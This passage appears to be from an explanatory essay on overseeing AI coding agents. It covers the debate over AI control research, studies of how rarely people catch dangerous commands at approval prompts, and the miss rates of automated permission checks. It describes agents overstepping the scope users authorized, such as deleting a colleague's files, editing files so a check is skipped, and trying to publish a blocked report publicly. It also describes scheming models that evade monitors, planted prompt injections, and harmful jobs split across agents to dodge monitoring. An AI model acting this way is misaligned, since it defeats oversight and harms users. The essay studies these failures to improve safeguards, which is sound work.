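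Supporters therefore see control as a way to get through a dangerous period. They hope safeguards will hold long enough for people to use the first very capable models to learn how to make later ones trustworthy.

### Does it address the wrong danger?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks this plan is likely to fail even if the safeguards work. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that most of the risk of human extinction comes from later, superintelligent systems, and that early ones are dangerous mainly because they may produce "slop", meaning bad research on how to make their successors safe that looks fine at first glance. Nobody can safely check this research by building a superintelligence to see what happens, so a company might believe it had solved the problem, go ahead and lose control. A control evaluation wouldn't help, because no model in this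 scenario is scheming.

The table shows what the argument depends on. It gives the chance that humanity survives both an early risk from scheming models and a later risk from superintelligence, assuming the early risk is 10%, which is within the range that Wentworth finds sensible.

| | Later risk is 90% | Later risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither risk reduced | 9% | 81% |
| Early risk eliminated | 10% | 90% |
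| Later risk halved | 49.5% | 85.5% |

If the later risk is 90%, perfect control of early models adds one percentage point, while halving the later risk adds about forty. If the later risk is 10%, perfect control is the better choice.

The table treats the two risks as separate, but Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of control, has reason to think they are connected, because scheming models could sabotage research into making superintelligence safe and so raise the later risk too. In a reply to John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris calls it a reasonable account of control's main limitations but sees no reason to give control less than about 20% of safety research. He also counts getting useful research out of scheming models as part of the control problem, and admits he has no detailed estimate of how much control matters. About eight months later, Wentworth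 wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but never debated it. He said they differ on how likely early scheming is, and how hard it is to fix, compared with other problems.

This dispute is about how to divide research effort, and it doesn't weaken the case for testing the safeguards around an agent that can already move a bank's money. But slop is a familiar problem for anyone overseeing a long task. For example, the agent that used one fruit fly to represent a whole group produced research that looked fine but was wrong, without trying to deceive anyone.

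### Does it distract from making models trustworthy?

Researchers who work on control could work on alignment instead. Redwood Research wants investment in control to be at least similar to investment in alignment. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told Axios that aligning AI systems is always the first line of defense, and that other layers are there in case it fails.

Safeguards that make an untrustworthy model safe enough to sell also give the company less reason to fix the model. One commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* worries that getting useful research out of such models would speed up work on superintelligence at least as much as work on safety. Shlegeris responds that the same objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options.

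Control can also help alignment, because monitoring shows developers how their models behave. Google DeepMind has analyzed a million coding tasks by its agents. Shah and Flynn report that most of the events its monitor flagged came from misunderstandings or overeagerness rather than hostile intent. Developers can use examples like these to train better-behaved models. The examples may be much less useful against a scheming model, which would try to avoid being flagged.

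### What a pass leaves undecided

Those flagged events also show why this standard can't replace the other three. Safeguards built to stop a hostile model will catch some honest mistakes, such as an accidental deletion of important data, but a control evaluation measures only the serious harm its designers specified. The migrating agent could pass the evaluation and still produce a slow, buggy service, so someone has to review the work to find those problems.

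Passing doesn't ensure that an agent keeps its user informed, either. An agent that can't cause a catastrophe may still spend $200 of its user's money on something the user would have refused, or email a customer without permission. The consent and responsibility arguments for prior approval apply just as strongly to an agent that has passed.

Many of the safeguards that a control evaluation tests come from the other standards. The stop command, the morning review and the engineer who approves changes to the live database may all be part of the system that has to withstand a hostile model. If testers assume that the engineer reads every request carefully, but the engineer approves requests half asleep at three in the morning, the real system is weaker than the one that passed. Testers therefore need realistic figures for how often people catch a harmful action when an agent asks them to approve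 it.

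## Do people notice dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

When Anthropic tested 1,053 people in 2026, only 143 of them (13.6%) refused a clearly dangerous command from a coding agent. The rest approved it. If people did no better at work, they would approve about six of every seven dangerous actions.

### One dangerous command in each session

A research vendor recruited the testers, whom Anthropic describes as paid developers, for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text had changed.

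Anthropic also gave the commands to its automated check, a second AI system that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers approved. It allowed only 6 that testers refused.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
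| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring permission from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain why testers refused fewer of the later commands. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who click quickly may get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

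### How far the figure applies

With this many testers, sampling error alone would put the average between about 12% and 16%. Possible differences between how people behave in the test and at work create more uncertainty. The testers had no customer records to lose and knew little about which commands belonged in the project. An engineer who recognizes the name of the live database might stop at a command that someone unfamiliar with the project would approve. Some testers may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do real damage.

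These differences suggest that people would do better on their own projects, but other differences suggest they would do worse. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and real dangers are often less obvious than staged ones. For example, the command to delete branches on a remote server looked like a routine part of the cleanup the user had asked for.

Each tester faced only one staged danger, so the results also can't show how much people differ in their ability to notice dangers. About a seventh of the testers might catch nearly every danger, or every tester might catch about one in seven. If a minority is much better at this, a company could find those people and have them approve the actions.

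Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it published the result when it made the automated check the default for several plans. An independent repeat would be useful, but people would have to catch several times as many dangerous actions before their approval looked like a dependable safeguard.

### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. (Anthropic reported 93% in March 2026.) Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many people click without reading, but the rate alone can't establish that. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, an attentive person who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. Someone who refuses 3% of requests at random will approve 97% and catch only 3% of the dangerous ones. To tell these two people apart, a researcher has to know which requests were dangerous.

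Many users turn off approval prompts, which removes their chance to catch a dangerous command before it runs. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that many requests get little attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Reviewing the code wouldn't reveal that the agent had opened a file of passwords while working, because that leaves no trace in the code.

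Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

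Users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents. Plans come up less often than commands, are written in ordinary prose, and are easy to change before the work starts. This supports asking people to approve plans instead of individual commands. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

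An agent can also influence the judgment of the person who reviews its plan. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study a dataset with a coding agent and recommend a policy. At each of several decisions, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The analysts weren't missing errors, since neither option was wrong, but people who adopt an agent's reasoning this readily may not provide much of an independent check on its plans.

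### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists studied similar failures in cockpits and hospitals long before anyone had to approve an AI agent's commands. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, or to assume that all is well because it hasn't raised an alarm. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students in a simulated flight task had to respond to events shown on their instruments. Some had a computer aid that failed to announce certain events, although the instruments still showed them. These students responded correctly to 59% of those events, compared with 97% for students without the aid.

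People also become less vigilant when faults are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe measured this in 2013 by adding 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Other studies of agents report higher catch rates than Anthropic's, perhaps partly because dangerous actions were less rare in them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a short simulation of a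 day's work, in which 7 of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge requests, half of which would break a restriction the user had set.

| Study | Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 13.6% |
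| Wauters | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan, with approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, with an ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |

The rarity of harmful requests can't explain every difference in catch rates between the studies, because the tasks also differed too much. In Hossain and colleagues' study, requests were often harmful only because of something that had happened several steps earlier, whereas many of the threats in the game were obvious from the command itself. Still, the catch rate was by far the lowest in the study where harmful requests were rarest and people had no reason to expect one.

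Some of this inattention is reasonable. Suppose a command looks odd in a way that is 50 times as common among dangerous commands as among safe ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the odd command is dangerous = odds that any command is dangerous × 50.

An odd-looking command has about a 96% chance of being dangerous if a third of all commands are dangerous, but only about a 5% chance if one in 1,000 is. Someone who has checked dozens of odd-looking commands and found them harmless therefore has good reason to expect another false alarm. Even so, a 5% chance of wiping a database is worth a minute's delay.

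People also miss dangerous actions when they lose situation awareness, which is knowing what state the work is in and what is likely to happen next. The command that players of Wauters' game missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 65% approved. It runs whatever script the project's settings file contains under the name "analyze". In the game, the script sent data to an outside server, as the log just above the prompt showed. Outside a game, the script may not be on the screen at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it analyzes. One prompt asked for permission to run a setup file without showing the code inside.

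Lisanne Bainbridge described the long-term version of this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. But the operator still has to step in during the rare emergency that the machine can't handle, when skill and knowledge matter most.

### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

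Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An engineer who used to write migrations, for example, may now mostly approve them. The engineer gets worse at recognizing a bad command for lack of practice, and loses track of what the agent has done because they are less involved in the work. The requests keep coming, so the engineer begins to judge them by how fluent the explanation sounds. A more reliable agent gives the engineer even less practice, and its failures are easier to miss because they are rarer.

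They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the model did well, and may train later models on it. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, even if no developer intends this. Overseers will then scrutinize such summaries and plans even less.

The evidence is stronger for a short-term loss of attention than for a long-term loss of skill. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test happened within single sessions, and a night's sleep might reverse it. As evidence of the long-term loss, Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who feel distant from the code they review, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. Neither finding shows whether an overseer catches fewer dangerous commands after a year in the job.

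One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns pages to evaluate, whereas an agent asks people to authorize actions in the middle of a plan they have to keep in mind. This makes adapting harder, but people can still improve. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new ones, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study of code review fixed more defects after seeing their earlier results. But people learn from mistakes they find out about, and someone who approves a harmful command may never discover that it did harm.

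Mitchell and colleagues say better explanations and logs are part of the solution, but point out that an explanation helps only if the person still has the attention and knowledge to question it. Better tools also can't fix a job in which someone approves requests for eight hours without a break.

### Asking less often

Yan's experiment shows that reducing repetition by asking people only about the actions that matter is not enough to stop an agent's overreach. One group of participants approved or refused all 18 actions. Another first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the first group.

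People had approved most of the overreaching actions that went through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. People who reviewed each action individually approved 40% of such actions. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, though Yan didn't test this explanation.

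A third group saw only the requests that an AI model selected for their approval, an average of 10 per person. These included all seven cases of overreach, but participants blocked only 54% of those cases, slightly fewer than the 60% blocked by people who saw every request.

The experiment was unlikely to show much benefit from asking less often, because 18 prompts in about 11 minutes leave little time for fatigue to build up. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and participants may have welcomed the help. In Anthropic's test, which covered longer sessions, testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. Asking less often could keep people from getting worse at spotting dangerous actions over a session, but the requests they do see also have to be easier to judge.

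### Showing people more than the agent's account

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and a few steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

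The researchers divided the volunteers among four versions of the prompt. The most detailed version quoted the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the steps so far, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. A separate monitor supplied the facts, relying on its own record of the agent's actions and not on the agent's description of them.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
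|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

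This is the best evidence that redesign can help, but half of the requests were harmful, and the volunteers might have read much less closely if nearly all the requests had been safe. Approving the 2,100 actions of an overnight run at 33 seconds each would also take more than 19 hours, so a prompt like this is practical only for a short list of risky actions. The prompt can also show only what the monitor detects, and in a separate test the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations.

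A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a redesigned record of an agent's work. They found errors faster than with the old record, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier study by the same team, a participant believed an agent's log that listed three items added to a food order, though the basket contained only two. A prompt that showed the basket would have made this mistake much easier to catch.

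Interrupting people at the right moment may help as well. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, found that few people noticed when an attacker had taken control of their agent. More noticed when an alert halted the work than when a notice appeared at the start, but most still missed the attack. Technical experts did no better than other participants.

### Planted dangers, rotation and breaks

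Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. A company could do this much as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing a dangerous command that can't run. Anyone who approved it would learn of the mistake at once, and after several misses the company could give them a break, retrain them or move them to another job.

Planting dangerous commands might also improve attention by making danger less rare. In the earlier example, one command in 1,000 was dangerous, and an odd-looking command had a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the company adds one planted danger for every 100 commands, the chance that an odd-looking command should be refused rises to about 36%. But the planted commands have to resemble real threats, or people will learn to spot only the tests.

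Another suggestion, from Mitchell and colleagues, is to rotate people between tasks, or between doing a task with an agent and doing it alone. A 1996 flight-simulation study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy offers some support. People monitoring an automatic system detected few of its failures during the first 40 minutes. Some of them then did the task by hand for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures once the automation was back on. An engineer who occasionally does part of a migration by hand might benefit in the same way, but Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested rotation on people who oversee agents.

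They also propose shifts and compulsory breaks, and want the overseer to be independent of anyone who gains when the agent's work is approved. For example, an engineer who wants a migration finished by morning has a reason to approve the agent's actions at 3 a.m. Companies could also check whether approvals get faster while the work stays equally complex. But this is workplace surveillance, and staff who know about it can wait a few seconds before clicking.

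### A result that would show that redesign works

A convincing trial would have people approve actions on their own projects for several weeks, with dangerous requests as rare as the company could practically make them. It would randomly assign people to the ordinary prompt or a redesigned one and plant harmless copies of realistic threats without warning, including some that depend on earlier steps. The researchers would count the safe requests people refused as well as the dangerous ones they caught, because a design that made people refuse everything could otherwise appear to succeed. In Wauters' game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

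Such a trial is within reach of a large company. Reliably detecting an improvement of about eight percentage points, the gap between Hossain and colleagues' two best prompts, would take roughly 460 planted commands per design. If each person handles 500 requests a week and one of them is a plant, 46 people per design could provide that in ten weeks. (The true number would be somewhat higher, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.)

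The redesign would count as a success if people refused most of the planted dangerous actions, kept doing so after 50 prompts and in the tenth week, and approved nearly as many safe requests as before. Raising the refusal rate from 14% to 30% would be a real gain, but people would still approve 70% of the dangerous actions.

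## Can automated checks replace a person's approval?

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the company's automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands that people approved. But the commands in the study were obviously dangerous. In real work, an agent can also do harm by running a routine command on the wrong database, and a check can stop that only if it has enough information to recognize the mistake.

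### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's automated check is part of a setting called auto mode. Anthropic designed the check to skip many actions. The agent can read and search files freely because that changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project folder because an engineer can review those edits later through version control. The check handles most other actions, including running shell commands, making web requests, changing things outside the project and launching other agents.

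The check is a separate call to an AI model, which reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the check to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because outsiders could plant instructions in them. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Without the results, the check may be unable to identify what a command refers to. If an agent looks up a list of jobs and cancels one by number, the check receives the number but not the list that shows whose job it is.

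A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. If every action in an overnight run of 2,100 were checked, those rates would mean about 180 false alarms with the first stage alone and about eight with both. But the full check also missed more harmful actions. In 52 real cases where an agent overstepped, it missed 17%, while the first stage alone would have missed 6.6%.

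The model applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as irreversible deletion, sending data to outsiders, weakening security and skipping review on shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorized the action, and treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorize a mass deletion. Users can add rules and name the servers they trust. Anthropic later added a category of actions that the check should never approve, including sending code or passwords to an outside party. A user who wants to do one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

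When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. At Anthropic, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt, and the user had to choose the next step.

Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running in the background with no way to ask anyone, it ends the run. On long tasks, false alarms alone could reach the limit of twenty. At the pace of the agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce twenty blocks in about 19 hours.

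### From research preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview on one of its plans and recommended using it in isolated environments. The company presented it mainly as a safer choice for people who would otherwise turn off approval prompts, and called it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

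OpenAI introduced an equivalent for its Codex agent in April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a design that relies first on a sandbox, an isolated area with fixed limits on file and network access. A separate agent reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. In this design, the sandbox stays the same whether a person or an agent reviews the requests.

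In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three, so a person faced three interruptions instead of 720. On artificial test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped and 99.3% of those that resulted from planted instructions.

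Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming. A scheming model could make its request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

### Real sessions and outside testing

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It studied Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that came from accounts that had agreed to share data and that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

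This is weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have been more careful or had safer work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode ones, perhaps because they flag attempts that the check then blocked. The same percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto-mode sessions. A fair comparison would assign users to a mode at random and count harm across all their sessions.

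Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, looked for actions that the check wrongly allowed by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the check by giving it more information about its surroundings. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though that result includes attacks Anthropic had studied. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never received, the stronger check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

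Anthropic paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 situations in which outside content is meant to redirect an agent, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any check, so there was almost nothing for the check to stop. The Codex results are better evidence of the value of checking, because Auto-review cut the success rate from 19% to 5.8%. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) would love to believe Anthropic has solved the problem for its users, but wants more independent confirmation.

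False alarms are harder to judge from outside. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that about 10% of one team's sessions at the software company Gusto contained a block. This figure doesn't show how many blocks prevented accidents and how many stopped harmless commands. Vorwerck treats it as a sign that the check is useful, but many of the blocks could equally have been unnecessary.

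### The 81% miss rate

The least favorable result comes from an independent stress test in spring 2026. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or clean up old files and branches. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many objects they might affect and how important the system was. An answer key listed which objects the agent was allowed to change, and the forbidden objects often had names very similar to those of the allowed ones.

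The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these went beyond what the answer key permitted. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142, or 81%. It did not check 51 of those 115, because the agent had edited a file inside the project folder. For example, when the usual command for deleting stored objects was missing, the agent edited the file that listed them. Of the actions it did check, auto mode let through 70% of the forbidden ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

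In a November study, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested the automated checks in three products on the same requests (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The checks missed 54% of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code, an agent built on Chinese models. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help.

Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products broke only limits that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets, and it proposed deleting a colleague's. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but nobody had given that limit to the agent or the check.

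The researchers added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete. On the same recorded actions, the miss rate of Claude Code's check fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. The 67% comes from a repeat of the original test, since a check can give a different result when run again. When the agents redid the tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. However, the researchers took the sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, while an engineer writing them in practice may forget one.

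### Why the figures can all be right

A miss rate is a share of some collection of harmful actions, and the collections in these tests have little in common.

| Test | Harmful actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, after improvements | Artificial attacks in real coding sessions | 7% |
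| Ji and colleagues | Actions on the wrong target after an ambiguous request | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | The same kind of action, in a newer version | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | The same, with the limits stated | 8% |

The command alone can be enough for an automated check to detect an attempt to send passwords to a stranger, but not to determine that a file belongs to a colleague or that the user would mind. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

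Anthropic's figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overstepping that nobody noticed.

These figures don't give a particular company's miss rate, which depends on how often its staff give vague instructions and how much damage a wrong guess can do. They also don't show that people would do better on the ambiguous requests, because neither study asked people to judge them. An engineer who knows the project might recognize a colleague's files, but one who approves requests without reading them would approve the deletion too.

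Some dangers can escape both a person and an automated check. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a database migration command that the user had explicitly requested and auto mode allowed, but that also deleted three tables. The researchers' alternative runs a command in a sandbox and reports its effects before deciding whether to allow it. In this case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the system blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script. The sandbox added about half a second to each command it allowed, which is a small delay for an agent working overnight.

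### A thousand agents and one theorem

In November 2026, Anthropic described a project in which 1,000 agents, with nobody steering them, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours (Martin, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The first complete computer-checked proof, which Anthropic had published in September, took dozens of agents 11 days under a researcher's direction (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026).

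For the new run, Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove, the definitions they needed and 47 results from the earlier proof. One agent led and the other 999 helped, sharing notes and claiming tasks through a database. The only messages during the run were 19 automatic reminders to the lead agent of the time left.

Each agent worked on its own isolated virtual machine without internet access. An automated check examined every shell command and file edit before it ran, which closes the gap that let so many actions through in Ji and colleagues' test. A separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean so a computer could check them.

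Approving each action individually would have been impractical. If each agent had worked at the pace of the one that took 98 actions in 22 minutes, the team would have taken more than seven million actions. At 15 seconds per action, one person would have needed about sixteen working years to approve them all.

People still chose the theorem, cut off the internet and decided what would count as success. Anthropic calls the run a toy experiment, and few jobs are so easy to isolate or verify. An agent that migrates a live service eventually has to handle customer data, and no program can confirm that the result is what the customers wanted.

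Large teams of agents also create a problem for checks that examine one command at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members. In one incident, attackers divided a harmful job among several agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed. A monitor that examines the whole team's work is more likely to detect such a job, but if it runs afterwards, some of the harm may already be done.

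### Is control through rules human control?

Suppose an engineer sets the limits for a migration, and an automated check enforces them overnight without anyone approving individual actions. Supporters of such checks would say the engineer is in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control supports this view, because it allows the person in control to be far away when the action happens, as long as the system responds to that person's reasons. A check that applies the engineer's limits may respond to those reasons better than a tired engineer approving requests at night.

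Some of Anthropic's customers use auto mode this way. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ban the most dangerous deletion commands outright. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he doesn't want Claude to speak for him. An outright ban is the clearest case of control through rules, because Claude Code enforces it in every mode, regardless of the check's result. Both the agents and the checks followed human limits much better once someone had written them down, which also supports this view.

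The argument is weaker for a user who writes no rules and accepts the defaults. Anthropic's staff, who wrote the defaults and understand the check, know nothing about the user's database, and the user, who knows the database, may never have read the rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires someone who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, and in this case there may be no such person.

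Opponents also object that when a check approves an action, nobody understands that particular act. A person who approves a deletion gives permission for it, but a check's approval is only a model's guess that the user would permit it. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. In one run of Yang and colleagues' study, with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. If an agent needs its user's permission because it acts in the user's name, it needs that permission even when the risk of harm is low.

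Supporters can reply that permission can cover a whole class of actions, as it does with a company card. This works when the class is clear, such as edits to a test copy. It works less well when the class is "anything that passes the check", because the user can't know in advance what that includes. A cloud engineer at Gusto seems to make roughly this distinction. He uses auto mode for most work but reviews each action himself when a session touches live infrastructure, because "you're still responsible for what happens".

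### Shared blind spots

A check adds little protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. In the products Yang and colleagues tested, the agent and the check always used models from the same company, and in Qwen Code they used the same model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, so the problem could get worse.

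Adding another check may help less than expected. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions. Only 1% get past both if their mistakes are independent, but 10% still do if both checks miss exactly the same actions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of models judging the same claims. With that correlation, about 3% would get past both checks, three times as many as if their mistakes were independent. Using models from different families made the errors less correlated but didn't reduce the blind spot.

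Giving the checks different information may work better. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) had AI models each read one of three records, such as the invoice or the company's list of suppliers, and then approve or block a payment. Every attack that reliably got a fraudulent payment approved worked through one record and fooled only the models that read it. Zanolini recommends requiring approval from models that read at least two different records. On new data, this rule was as safe as the best rule that only counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. Adding an ordinary program that compares the payment details gave further protection, because nobody can persuade it. Payments are unusually well suited to this method because a company already keeps several records of what it owes, while for an ambiguous cleanup request there may be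 no second record of what the user meant.

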